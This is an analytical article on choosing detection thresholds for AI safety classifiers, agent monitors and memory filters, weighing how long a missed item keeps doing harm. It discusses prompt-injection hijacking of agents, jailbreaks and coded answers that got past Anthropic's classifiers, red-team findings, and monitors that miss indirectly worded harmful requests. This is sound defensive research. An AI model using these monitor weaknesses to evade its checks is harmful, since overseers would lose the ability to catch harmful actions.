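# Setting detection thresholds by how long an error persists in AI systems

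## How a detection threshold follows from the costs of its errors

A detection threshold is the score above which an automated check acts on an item, for example by blocking it, removing it or passing it to a person. AI companies use safety classifiers to check user requests and model answers, monitors to check the actions of AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools), and filters to check the documents used to train the next model. All of these checks let some harmful items through and stop some harmless ones, and moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. Developers usually set the threshold by the share of requests that the check gets wrong, as if every mistake did the same harm. Setting it by persistence means also counting how long a missed item goes on doing harm. This extends an older result from decision theory, in which the threshold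 follows from how much harm each kind of mistake does.

### Scores, flags and base rates

A classifier is a program, today often a language model, that reads an item and gives it a score, usually between 0 and 1. The threshold determines which scores lead the system to stop an item. With a threshold of 0.5, the system stops an item that scores 0.62 and lets through one that scores 0.31. Lowering the threshold stops more harmful items but also more harmless ones.

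A monitor for hijacked agents shows how the counts work. An attacker hijacks an agent by planting instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email or a web page, so that it works for the attacker instead of the user. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested a released monitor called AlignmentCheck, which prompts a language model to judge whether an agent's latest action pursues a goal the user never set. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judging model, AlignmentCheck flagged 88.3% of hijacked sessions and 3.8% of harmless ones in a set of recorded agent runs. If 2% of 10,000 sessions are hijacked, those rates give the following counts.

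| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked | 177 | 23 | 200 |
| Harmless | 372 | 9,428 | 9,800 |
| Total | 549 | 9,451 | 10,000 |

The 372 harmless sessions that the monitor flagged are false positives, and the 23 hijacked sessions it didn't flag are misses. The base rate, the share of all sessions that are harmful before any filtering, is 2%. Recall is the share of harmful sessions that the monitor flags, here 177 out of 200, or 88%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 177 out of 549, or 32%. The per-request error rate is the share of all sessions that are either false positives or misses, here 395 out of 10,000, or about 4%.

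So a monitor that judges 96% of sessions correctly is wrong in two flags out of three. Harmless sessions outnumber hijacked ones by 49 to 1, so the 4% of harmless sessions it flags outnumber the 96% of hijacked sessions it catches. On a test set with equal numbers of both, the same monitor would have a precision of about 96%. The per-request error rate hides this problem. A monitor that never flagged anything would have an error rate of only 2%, compared with 4% for this one.

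The 32% precision is a loose estimate, with a 95% interval of 20% to 59%, because the test included only 392 harmless runs. On a second benchmark, the same monitor flagged 31% of the sessions without a successful attack, which lowers precision to about 5% at a 2% attack rate. Abbasi and colleagues trace the effect to Stefan Axelsson's work on computer intrusion detection in 2000, yet attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets in the eleven evaluations of agent monitors they audited. Some newer benchmarks correct for it. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which covers monitors that must predict an unethical action before it happens, reports precision at a base rate of 8%. No model in that test reached both 75% recall and 70% precision.

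### The cost rule

Whether a detector's precision is too low, for example at two wrong flags for each right one, depends on how bad a wrong flag is compared with a miss.

Let p be the classifier's score for an item, and suppose the score is calibrated, which means that of the items with a score of 0.1, about one in ten is harmful. Then p is the probability of harm. Let K be the cost of blocking a harmless item and M the cost of missing a harmful one, and let correct decisions cost nothing. Blocking the item is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p)K. Letting it through is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is pM. Blocking is the cheaper choice when

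(1 − p)K < pM,

and collecting the terms in p gives

p > K/(K + M).

With equal costs the threshold is one half. With K = 1 and M = 20 it is 1/21, or about 0.048. If 21 items each have a 1 in 21 chance of being harmful, blocking them all stops about 20 harmless items at a cost of 1 each, and letting them all through means about one miss at a cost of 20. The two choices cost the same, and at any higher probability of harm blocking costs less. Only the ratio of M to K matters, so neither cost has to be in dollars.

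The usual reference for the rule is Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001), which is cited in the guide to tuning thresholds by cost from scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library. A threshold of 0.048 means blocking items that are up to about 95% likely to be harmless. Elkan gives a similar example from banking, where a bank can be right to refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

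His card example also lets the costs differ from item to item. Refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $20 in annoyance, refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20, approving fraud loses the whole amount, and approving a legitimate payment earns 2% of it. K is the difference in value between approving and refusing a legitimate payment, and M is the difference between refusing and approving a fraudulent one. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $10 payment when the probability of fraud passes 40%, a $100 payment at about 15%, and a $1,000 payment at just under 4%. The classifier is the same in all three cases, but the threshold falls as the payment grows because missing a larger fraud loses more money.

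Elkan also warns that all costs must be measured from the same baseline. A well-known set of German loan data comes with a cost table in which refusing a good customer costs 1 and refusing a bad one costs 0. These entries should be equal, because a refused loan leaves the bank with the same cash whoever applied. The table counts a lost profit as a cost in one place and leaves it out in another. This mistake is easy to make with harms as vague as those of a missed chat answer.

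The same formula appears in current work on agents. Long tasks fill an agent's working context with old steps, and in *StateComp*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier to decide when the agent can safely replace an old step with a summary. C_unsafe is the cost of compressing a step that the agent still needs, and C_miss is the cost of keeping one that it no longer needs, which is mostly some extra text to process. They prove that compression is worthwhile once the probability that a step is replaceable reaches C_unsafe/(C_unsafe + C_miss), which is K/(K + M) with C_unsafe as K and C_miss as M. Here, though, the lasting damage comes from a false positive, because the agent cannot retrieve the original step, and this damage raises the threshold.

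Wang and colleagues chose the 0.60 threshold in their experiments from validation data without estimating the cost of either error, which is common practice. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) gives two other methods that don't require cost estimates. One chooses the threshold that maximizes the sum of recall and the share of harmless items correctly passed (the Youden index). The other sets the threshold at the lowest score of any known harmful item, so that the detector catches all of them.

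A threshold chosen without considering the costs of errors still implies a ratio between them. For calibrated scores, the Youden index is highest when the threshold is set at a probability of harm equal to the base rate. If the base rate is 2%, that threshold is right only if a miss costs 49 times as much as a false positive. A developer may well agree with that ratio, but it depends only on how rare attacks are and doesn't account for how much harm they do.

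Weights on error rates can mislead in the other direction. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's detectors for requests that seek help with cyberattacks. The team chose thresholds by minimising a weighted error, with a weight of 50 on the false-positive rate for ordinary traffic and 5 on the miss rate. Each rate is a share of its own group, and the weights reflect how rare attacks are, so they don't mean that the team considers a false positive ten times as bad as a miss. If one request in a thousand were an attack, the same weights would treat one missed attack as about as bad as 100 wrong flags on ordinary requests.

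### Why 0.5 is often a poor cutoff

All of this assumes that the score is a probability, which it often isn't. One reason is that developers tend to train classifiers on a much higher proportion of harmful examples than real traffic contains. Elkan corrects for this by multiplying the item's odds of harm by the ratio of the base-rate odds in real traffic to those in the training data. The correction holds as long as the harmful and harmless items themselves look the same in both. Suppose a classifier trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples gives an item a score of 0.71, or odds of about 2.45 to 1. If 2% of real traffic is harmful, the base-rate odds are 1 to 49 instead of 1 to 1, so the item's real odds are 2.45 to 49 and its probability of harm is about 0.048. For this classifier, the threshold for K = 1 and M = 20 is therefore a score of 0.71, well above the customary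 0.5.

Other classifiers err the opposite way and miss harmful prompts. Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) built *SEA-SafeguardBench*, a test of 21,640 samples in English and seven Southeast Asian languages, and varied the threshold for three safety models. For Google's ShieldGemma 9B and Meta's LlamaGuard-3 8B, F1, which combines precision and recall into one number, peaked at a threshold of around 0.1 and fell as the threshold rose. They call the fixed threshold of 0.5 "often suboptimal". A threshold can also hide how well a model separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. On general English prompts, the smaller ShieldGemma 2B scored 83.1 out of 100 on a measure of that separation across all thresholds, but its F1 was only 44.8, with a false-positive rate of 5.2%. That F1 and false-positive rate together imply that it caught only about three in ten harmful prompts.

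That doesn't make 0.1 the right setting for live traffic, because F1 treats a miss and a false positive as equally bad, and roughly half of the general prompts were harmful. The test does show that 0.5 was a poor choice for two of the three models, even when both errors count equally. The threshold barely affected the third, Google's general-purpose Gemma-3 27B, which tended to flag too much. Some developers have already dropped the single cutoff. *PGuard* (2026), for example, sets a separate threshold for each category of harm, ranging from 10% to 99%.

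Poor calibration is harder to overcome, especially for thresholds as low as 0.048. The usual measure is expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) found that safety models were generally overconfident, and that even two of the better ones had average errors above 10%. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), the best model had an average error of 8.75%. That is larger than the 0.048 threshold itself, although an average over all scores doesn't show how large the error is at low scores.

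*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports that a single adjustment cut the error of a model that outputs only a label from 4.3% to 1.5%. A model that reasoned before its verdict put 99.8% of its scores at zero or one, so moving the threshold between those extremes would change almost none of its decisions, whatever the costs of its errors.

### Two-stage filters

A low threshold produces many false positives, and a two-stage filter makes each one less harmful. The first stage is a fast, over-cautious check, and whatever it flags goes to a slower, more precise second stage that makes the final decision. A false positive at the first stage therefore blocks nobody and only leads to a second check. If that check counts as 0.01 on the scale where a miss counts as 20, and the second stage makes no mistakes, an item is worth sending on when its probability of harm exceeds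 0.0005.

Real second stages make mistakes. Suppose one reviewed the 549 flags in the table above, confirmed 95% of the hijacked sessions among them and cleared 90% of the harmless ones. It would leave 168 correct flags and 37 wrong ones, so precision would rise from 32% to 82% while recall fell from 88% to 84%. The second stage would have reviewed only 5.5% of the sessions. The first threshold has to be low because the second stage could not catch the 23 hijacked sessions that were never flagged.

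Kramár and colleagues use a variant with two thresholds. A probe, a very small classifier, first reads the activations Gemini already computes while processing a request. Requests that score below the lower threshold pass, those above the upper one are flagged, and only the uncertain ones in between go to a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone and used roughly a fiftieth of the compute. The error bars overlap, so the reduction in weighted errors is less certain than the saving in compute.

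### What an equal count of requests leaves out

Recall, precision and the per-request error rate are all calculated by counting items. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) defines safety risk as the share of malicious inputs that get past the filter, and *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) defines its miss rate for monitors in the same way. Each miss counts equally, regardless of what happens afterward.

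In one of the 23 hijacked sessions that the monitor missed, the agent puts a false sentence into a draft, and the user deletes it a minute later. In another, the agent saves the same sentence to a memory file that it will read at the start of every later task. Both misses count equally in the monitor's 88% recall, and a single value of M for all sessions would treat them as equally harmful. The cost rule allows M to vary between sessions, just as the bank can treat a $1,000 payment differently from a $10 one, but someone has to work out how much more harm the second miss does.

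## Adding how long, how often and how widely a miss does harm

The false sentence does more harm in the memory file than in the deleted draft. How much more depends on how many tasks the agent starts, how long the sentence stays in the file, and what effects remain after someone deletes it. A persistence-weighted threshold is one that includes all three factors in the harm counted for a miss.

### The cost of a miss that stays

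A memory file has a write path and a read path. The write path is where an item enters a store that people or models will read later, such as an agent's memory, a search index, a public web page or a training set. The read path is where a person sees the item or a model uses it. Developers can check items on either path. *Speed-Running Content Moderation*, an essay by a former member of Meta's AI safety staff, describes a new safety team's first instinct as "guarding all writes", which means checking each post when its author submits it, before anyone else sees it.

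The read-to-write ratio is the average number of times each written item is read. A chat answer that the user reads once has a ratio of 1. Persistence is how long a missed item, or its effect, does harm before someone corrects it. Blast radius is how many people, systems or records one miss can affect.

Let h be the harm a missed item does at each read, r the number of reads per day, T the number of days until someone removes the item, and L the harm that remains after removal. The cost of a miss is then

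M = h × r × T + L.

Suppose a false note does 20 units of harm each time the agent reads it, where one unit is the harm of wrongly blocking a single chat answer. The agent starts ten tasks a day and reads the note each time. The user finds and deletes the note after 20 days. That makes 200 reads, so M is 20 × 10 × 20 = 4,000 if deleting the note ends the harm.

Correcting the original sentence often doesn't end the harm, and L covers what remains. The agent may have copied the sentence into other notes, emailed it to a customer or acted on it by paying the wrong supplier. If the agent made three copies and read each 50 times before anyone corrected them, L would be 3 × 50 × 20 = 3,000. For training data, L includes whatever the model learned from the document, since deleting the document afterward doesn't change the model's weights.

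The formula has no separate symbol for blast radius because the other terms already include it. If ten agents share a memory, r includes the reads of all ten. If a single read leads an agent to damage several systems, that damage belongs in h, and copies in other stores belong in L. If the 200 reads came from ten agents that each read the note once a day for 20 days, multiplying 4,000 by ten would count each read ten times. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a framework for judging the risk of agents' actions, separates these quantities by scoring a harm's intensity, scale and reversibility individually. Leaked credentials get the same intensity score whether the agent sends them to one person or to a thousand, and only the scale score changes.

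### What a wrong block loses

With M at 4,000, a very low threshold looks right. If blocking a good note does 1 unit of harm (K = 1), the rule K/(K + M) gives a threshold of 1/4,001, or about 0.00025, so the system should block any note with more than about a 1 in 4,000 chance of being false.

But the agent would have read a good note 200 times too. If each read is worth 1 to the user, blocking the note loses the user 200, and the threshold is 200/4,200, or about 0.048. A chat answer that the user reads once, with K = 1 and M = 20, has the same threshold, because the 200 reads multiply the losses from both errors and the factor of 200 cancels.

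The read count alone therefore doesn't change the threshold. The threshold falls when the harm from a false note outlasts the benefit lost by wrongly blocking a note. For example, if the user can replace a wrongly blocked note, limiting the loss to 5 units, while a false note still does 4,000 units of harm, the threshold falls to about 0.0012.

| Case | K | M | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat answer with one read | 1 | 20 | 0.048 |
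| Note, where a wrong block costs 1 in all | 1 | 4,000 | 0.00025 |
| Note that the user can replace for 5 | 5 | 4,000 | 0.0012 |
| Note, where a wrong block loses 200 useful reads | 200 | 4,000 | 0.048 |
| Note useful for 10 reads if good, harmful for 200 if false | 10 | 4,000 | 0.0025 |
| Note useful for 200 reads if good, harmful for 10 if false | 200 | 200 | 0.5 |
| Note with 200 reads either way and a lasting harm of 4,000 | 200 | 8,000 | 0.024 |

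A good note and a false one can last for different lengths of time. A note about this week's travel plans may be useful for ten reads, while a false instruction hidden in it misleads the agent for 200. The reverse happens where people correct errors quickly. If the user catches a false note after ten reads, but a good one would have been useful for 200, then missing the false note and blocking the good one each do 200 units of harm, and the system should block a note only if it is more likely false than true.

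Lasting harm has a less obvious effect. If good and false items both get n reads, and each read of a good one is worth b, the threshold is

b/(b + h + L/n).

The number of reads, n, affects the threshold only through L/n, the lasting harm per read. With b = 1, h = 20 and L = 4,000, the threshold is 0.024 for an item with 200 reads and 0.0024 for an item with ten. The item with fewer reads needs the lower threshold because blocking it gives up less, while missing it does the same lasting harm.

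A blocked note can be replaced with little harm only if someone notices that it is missing. If that takes two days at ten reads a day, and restoring the note adds another 5, K is 25 and the threshold is about 0.006. If nobody notices, K returns to 200. Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Selective Memory for Artificial Intelligence*, propose a memory for language models that archives rejected notes instead of deleting them. Archiving and deleting gave the same accuracy in their test, since the active memory held the same notes either way, but only archiving allowed a rejected note to be restored. They recommend starting with a strict filter and relaxing it if too much is missing from the memory. By contrast, Wang and colleagues, whose agent could not recover a summarized step, labeled every unclear case as a step to keep.

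According to *Speed-Running Content Moderation*, platforms intervene more aggressively when a post's potential audience is larger and when the platform itself recommends the post. This seems to contradict the cancelling of reads, because a larger audience makes both errors more harmful. Replaceability may also explain this practice. When a platform holds back a good post from its recommendations, another post takes the slot, so viewers lose only the difference in value between the two. The held-back post's author still loses the whole audience, so the practice is easier to justify if the platform counts only what viewers lose.

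Even a correct block can cost the user money. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (Bhatia and Neuman, 2026) describes an assistant agent that pays a holding deposit on an apartment, after which the letting agency's agent demands the renter's complete bank history. A security monitor rightly stops the exchange, and the renter loses the deposit. Suppose losing the deposit is a loss of 10 and giving in to an improper demand is a loss of 20. Stopping then loses 10 whether or not the demand is improper, so a miss is only 10 worse than a correct stop. The monitor should therefore stop the exchange when the probability that the demand is improper exceeds one half. If a correct stop were counted as no loss, the threshold would be one third.

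### Costs that differ from item to item

Elkan's bank lowers its threshold as payments get larger, but the same cancelling limits how far it falls. The bank earns 2% on a legitimate payment, so the loss from a wrong refusal also grows with the amount. The fixed $20 cost of annoying a customer matters less and less, and the threshold levels off at 0.02/1.02, or just under 2%, after which larger payments barely lower it. The threshold for a $1 million payment is still about half the threshold for a $1,000 one.

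scikit-learn's *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning* works through the same problem with €5 for annoying a customer and €50 for catching a fraud. Those figures put the threshold for a €10 payment at 8% instead of 40%, yet the floor for very large payments is the same, because it depends only on the 2%. Reads of a memory note behave like the amount of a payment. Once the lost reads outweigh the fixed nuisance of a blocked note, more reads hardly change the threshold.

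A bank knows the amount before it decides, but nobody knows how often an agent will read a note it has just written. *Learning and Making Decisions When Costs and Probabilities are Both Unknown* (Zadrozny and Elkan, 2001) studies decisions where both the cost of an error and its probability must be estimated. It points out that costs and probabilities are generally not independent, and that the examples with known costs don't represent all examples. Both problems arise with stored notes. The false notes may be the ones the agent reads most. Only notes that pass the filter build up a read count, so those counts can mislead a developer about the notes the filter blocks.

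### Where to spend checking effort

Read counts cancel out in the choice between blocking and allowing an item, but they affect how much checking is worthwhile. If a chat answer has a 1 in 21 chance of being harmful, blocking it and allowing it both have an expected loss of about 0.95, so even a perfect check is worth no more than that. For the note with 200 reads, the limit is about 190.

*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) models social media moderation mathematically. A post's harm per period is its number of views times the harm per view, which is negative if the post does good. The software keeps a post if its expected harm per period is negative, regardless of how long people will keep viewing it. That length of time affects only which posts go to human reviewers.

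Suppose a post has a 30% chance of doing 2 units of harm a day and a 70% chance of doing 1 unit of good a day. Keeping it has an expected loss of 0.6 units a day and removing it 0.7, so the software should keep it whether it lasts one day or 100. But the total expected loss from keeping it is 0.6 units over one day and 60 over 100 days. If a review is equivalent to a loss of 5 units, only the 100-day post is worth reviewing. The post's lifetime cancels exactly out of the choice between keeping and removing it under the model's assumption that views stay constant over that lifetime.

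The read-to-write ratio also affects whether to check a note when the agent saves it or each time the agent reads it. A note that is read 200 times needs one check at saving or 200 at reading, so the single check can use up to 200 times as much compute as each of the others without using more in total. A developer could have a large model look up the note's sources when the agent saves it, but use only a small classifier if the check has to run at every read. When most notes are never used, checking at reading can require fewer checks. If an agent writes 1,000 notes and later reads 100 of them once each, checking at reading takes 100 checks instead of 1,000.

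Zahn and Chana compared how many language model calls are needed when filtering on the write path and on the read path. Their filter on the write path scores a note by its source and novelty without calling a model, so answering a question takes one call. The filter on the read path has a model judge each of eight retrieved passages before it answers, so each question takes nine calls. They still prefer the read path when questions are rare, when the store changes too fast to check each new note, or when the system has no information about sources.

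Whatever the number of calls, a check at reading can also take into account the task the agent needs the note for and anything developers have learned about attacks since the agent saved it. An improved filter on the write path doesn't affect notes already in the store unless someone rescans the whole store.

### Deferring the decision

A check that sends doubtful items to a reviewer adds a third option to blocking and allowing. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, Chow (1970) derived the best rule for a classifier that can abstain. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* explains that, under this rule, the classifier should abstain when the expected loss from its best guess exceeds the loss from abstaining.

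Let D be the loss from a review, and suppose the reviewer is always right. Review then has the lowest expected loss when D is less than both pM and (1 − p)K, or when p is between D/M and 1 − D/K. With D = 0.5, a chat answer with K = 1 and M = 20 should go to review when its probability of harm is between 0.025 and 0.5. For the note with 200 reads, where K = 200 and M = 4,000, the range is 0.000125 to 0.9975. The threshold between blocking and allowing is 0.048 for both, but the persistent item is worth reviewing over a far wider range of probabilities. The low first threshold of a two-stage filter comes from the same rule, with the second check in place of the reviewer.

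A range that wide could send almost every note to review, and reviewers have limited time. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) measured the effects of caution in a system that repairs failing software services. The system acts by itself only if it is confident enough that it could roll the repair back. Raising the required confidence from 0.3 to 0.9 cut the harm rate from 12% to below 2%, but it also raised the human intervention rate from 5% to 80% and lowered the successful recovery rate from 94% to 65%. These figures come from a single benchmark with five types of fault.

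Lykouris and Weng handle the limit by raising the penalty for a review as more similar posts wait, so the system sends fewer posts to review when the queue is long. That doesn't help if reviewers stop paying attention. Bhatia and Neuman warn that constant requests for confirmation train users to approve without reading, and a reviewer who approves everything adds cost without catching any misses.

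### Related rules

No published rule appears to combine reads, duration, lasting harm and the benefit lost by a wrong block in one threshold. The persistence-weighted threshold combines these parts, but each is well known, and several recent rules for AI agents use some of them.

*SoK: Trust-Authorization Mismatch in LLM Agent Interactions* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. In its rule, an agent may act if the system's trust in it, divided by the risk of the action, is high enough. In a middle range the system asks the user, and below that it refuses. The risk is the highest of three scores, which rate how confidential the data is, how hard the action is to reverse and how far its effects spread. An action that scores 0.8 for irreversibility and lower for confidentiality therefore has a risk of 0.8 whether its spread scores 0.1 or 0.8, while in the formula for M a wider spread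 always adds harm. The risk score also leaves out the number of reads and the harm of refusing a good action.

In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) of the US Federal Reserve adapt the formula that banks use for expected credit losses. They define expected harm as the probability of a harmful action times its severity times its blast radius. Severity is lower when someone is more likely to detect the harm in time and repair it. Blast radius can be a separate factor as long as severity means the harm to each record or account. The product corresponds to pM, the expected harm from letting an item through, and does not include K.

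Bhatia and Neuman think reversibility should be the main basis for the threshold. The formula for M partly supports this, since an action nobody can undo has a large L. But a wrong block can be just as irreversible, as in their example of the lost deposit, and then K rises too. They also suspect that easy ways of undoing mistakes will tempt developers to weaken their checks, although they haven't measured this. A higher threshold is right if M really is lower, but developers may save the effort of checking while users suffer from the mistakes. M therefore has to include harm to people other than the developer.

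### What the rule assumes

The rule depends on calibrated scores, which are hard to verify at very low probabilities. At a threshold of 0.00025, one in 4,000 items with that score should be harmful. To estimate the true rate to within roughly 20%, a developer needs about 25 harmful examples, which means labeling about 100,000 items. At a threshold of 0.048, the same estimate requires labeling about 525.

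Testing a whole model before release has the same problem. In an example from *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), a regulator judges that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and starts by assuming a 50% chance that the model is unsafe. If an unsafe model would fail once in 100 tries, the regulator needs at least 915 tests without a failure before approving it. If it would fail once in 10,000 tries, the regulator needs at least 92,097.

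*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule for deferral is no longer optimal when the probabilities are wrong, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes. *When to Remember, When to Abstain* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for agent memory, where the same confidence score can mean different things for different kinds of statement. These thresholds correct for inconsistent scores, so a developer might need them even if every false note did equal harm.

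The formula also assumes that harms add up, so 200 reads do 200 times the harm of one. This assumption fails if the first read already leaks a password, or if poisoned training documents do harm only in sufficient numbers. The benefits of a good note may not grow with each read either, since the agent may need a fact only once.

Reads and duration are forecasts, and waiting is sometimes better than acting on a forecast. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one text post and one video arrive each period and a reviewer has time for only one of them. Left unreviewed, the text post does 2 units of harm per period for five periods. The video does 3 units in the first period and then, with equal probability, either none or 6 in each of the next four. Its expected harm is 15 units, against 10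 for the text post, so a rule based on expected harm always reviews the video. Half of those reviews go to videos that were about to lose their audience. If the platform reviews the text post and waits one period, it learns which videos are spreading. In simulations with real YouTube view histories and artificial probabilities of a violation, a method based on this idea reduced views of violating posts by at least 3.6% compared with existing practice over a wide range of review capacity.

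Forecasts based on ordinary items become unreliable when an attacker is involved. An attacker can word a false note so that it looks harmless, matches many of the agent's tasks and escapes notice for a long time, which lowers p and raises r and T together. Nagaraj and Lee similarly warn that one attack can worsen all three of their own factors, making harmful actions more likely, harder to detect and wider in reach. In their simulation with illustrative numbers, the true expected loss was 2.1 times the product of the three factors' averages.

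Finally, a single threshold allows only one response, but many systems have several. Suppose the agent can keep a doubtful note with a warning attached, which halves the harm of a false note but loses 0.1 each time a good note is read. For the note with 200 reads, a warning is better than doing nothing once the probability of harm passes about 1%, and blocking is better than a warning only above about 8%. A single threshold at 4.8% would leave some notes without a useful warning and block others for which a warning would be enough.

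## Filters on chat answers that are read once

A per-request error rate suits chat answers better than it suits most other AI outputs, because one user reads the answer once and it isn't stored where other people or models will find it. If the harm ended with that reading, a developer could reasonably tune a filter by counting its mistakes.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls its filters Constitutional Classifiers. They look for requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on artificial conversations generated from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what is allowed. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a prototype that withstood thousands of hours of attacks but refused too many harmless requests, and an updated version that refused only an extra 0.38%. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*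 reports that the first generation cut the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) from 86% to 4.4% and added 23.7% to computing costs.

### Judging the whole exchange

The first generation of these filters used one classifier for the user's request and another for the model's answer, and the second never saw the request. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* how attackers exploited this separation, for example with coded answers that look harmless to anyone who hasn't read the request. The researchers replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which continually checks the answer against the request as the model writes.

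A filter on chat answers has to act before the user reads the answer. Deleting a false note from an agent's memory prevents later reads, but a chat answer is read only once, so deleting it afterward has no such benefit. Even a check that runs while the answer is being written can come too late. In one test, Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as stopped if the classifier flagged the exchange at any point, and they acknowledge that this may understate the attackers' success. A user could have read a useful part of the answer before the flag.

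### Escalating before refusing

The exchange classifier needed 50% more computing than the pair it replaced, so Cunningham and colleagues screened traffic first with a classifier that needed less. They set the first classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks, which sent about 10% of traffic to the exchange classifier. Refusing that many requests would make a chat model nearly useless, but escalating them only takes some extra computing, so even a weak first classifier can have a low threshold.

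This version needed 5.4 times less computing than the exchange classifier. Using a newer model in the second stage cut computing by a factor of three by itself, so the two-stage design and other changes account for just under a factor of two. The final version uses a probe as its first stage, like Google DeepMind's detectors for Gemini.

| System | Computing cost (first design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attack queries | Live requests refused |
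|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, small model first | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, probe first | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues measured the final version's refusal rate by running it on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. Out of every million requests, the probe would escalate about 55,000 and the whole system would refuse about 500. If the system refused every request the probe escalated, it would refuse 110 times as many. The new design explains less of the drop in refusal rate from 0.38% to 0.05% than it seems to, because their later build of the first design refused only 0.073% of requests.

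Nobody knows how many of the 500 refusals are correct. Suppose ten of the million requests were real attempts to get help with a weapon, and the system refused all ten. The other 490 refusals would be wrong, and worthwhile only if a miss were more than 49 times as bad as a wrong refusal. It is easy to accept that a miss is that much worse when the filter is for weapons, but hard when it is for insults.

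The table's vulnerability counts come from red-teaming, in which people attack a system to test it. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions about weapons. In about 1,700 hours on the final version, red-teamers found one, and nobody found a universal jailbreak that got answers to all eight with half the detail an unprotected model gives. Finding only one doesn't show that the probe made the system more robust, because at the previous version's rate of discovery, red-teamers would find 1.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 queries, and one or none about half the time. Experts outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks for that previous version, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

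### What a filter adds to the model's own refusals

A harmful answer reaches the user only if the model writes it and the filter lets it through. Yet developers usually measure a filter's recall on all harmful requests, including those the model would refuse anyway. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, measured recall separately on the requests the model answered.

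Karne prepared three versions of each of 647 harmful requests, keeping the aim the same but wording it indirectly, directly or bluntly. Given eight tries at each version, Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT answered 12 of the blunt requests at least once and 340 of the indirect ones. When it answered only the softer wordings of a request, most of its answers were harmful. Karne then tested seven monitors, with each threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary harmless chats. The monitor Qwen3Guard flagged 55% of the indirect requests that the model refused but only 26% of those it answered. About 250 of the 647 indirect requests therefore got past both the model and Qwen3Guard, compared with about 205 if the two had failed independently.

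All seven monitors did worse on the requests the model answered, whatever the wording. Karne traces this to a weakness shared by the model and the monitors, which both treat blunt wording as a sign of harm. In one experiment, Karne left the text of indirect requests unchanged but shifted Qwen3Guard's internal activations toward those that blunt requests produce, and the share it flagged rose from 26% to 100%.

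The cost rule can take the model's refusals into account. Let q be the chance that the model would answer a harmful request. Letting such a request through then has an expected cost of qM instead of M, and the threshold becomes

K/(K + qM).

With K = 1 and M = 20, the threshold is 0.73 for Karne's blunt requests (q of about 2%) and 0.087 for the indirect ones (q of about 53%). A filter should therefore be far stricter with indirect requests, but monitors score those lowest. These values of q describe a persistent user, because Karne counted a request as answered if any of eight tries succeeded.

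Even with thresholds low enough to flag 10% of harmless chats, the four monitors in Karne's test that read only the request's text still missed more than a third of the requests that the model refused when worded bluntly but answered when worded more softly. Adding a second monitor, so that either one could flag a request, also did little. No pair did better than the best single monitor when the total false positive rate was held at 1%.

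Cunningham and colleagues found that combining monitors did help. Mistakes by their probe and language-model classifier were less correlated than mistakes by two language-model classifiers, and the probe and classifier together let fewer attacks through. Cunningham's team trained both monitors for one subject and tested them on jailbreaks in that subject, while Karne used general-purpose monitors on single requests. Karne's test also doesn't show how an exchange classifier would handle indirect requests. It may do better on them because its input includes the answer, which can be much plainer than the question.

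Retraining had a larger effect than changing thresholds. When Karne trained Qwen3Guard on all three wordings of harmful requests, its recall on answered indirect requests rose from 24% to 98%, but it then flagged 16% of indirectly worded harmless requests. Adding harmless requests in all three wordings to the training data reduced that rate to 1.1% but lowered recall to 89%. The retrained monitor still flagged 9% of harmless questions containing violent words, such as how to kill a running Python program, up from 0.4% before any retraining.

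The right threshold can also change when a developer updates the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports that the model rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics but gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did. q has risen for those harmful requests, so the same filter at the same threshold would let more harm through.

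### Reviewing flagged conversations together

Another of Anthropic's classifiers looks for conversations about building nuclear weapons. Anthropic developed it with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which supplied a list of warning signs. On hundreds of artificial test prompts, it caught 94.8% of the harmful ones and flagged none of the harmless ones.

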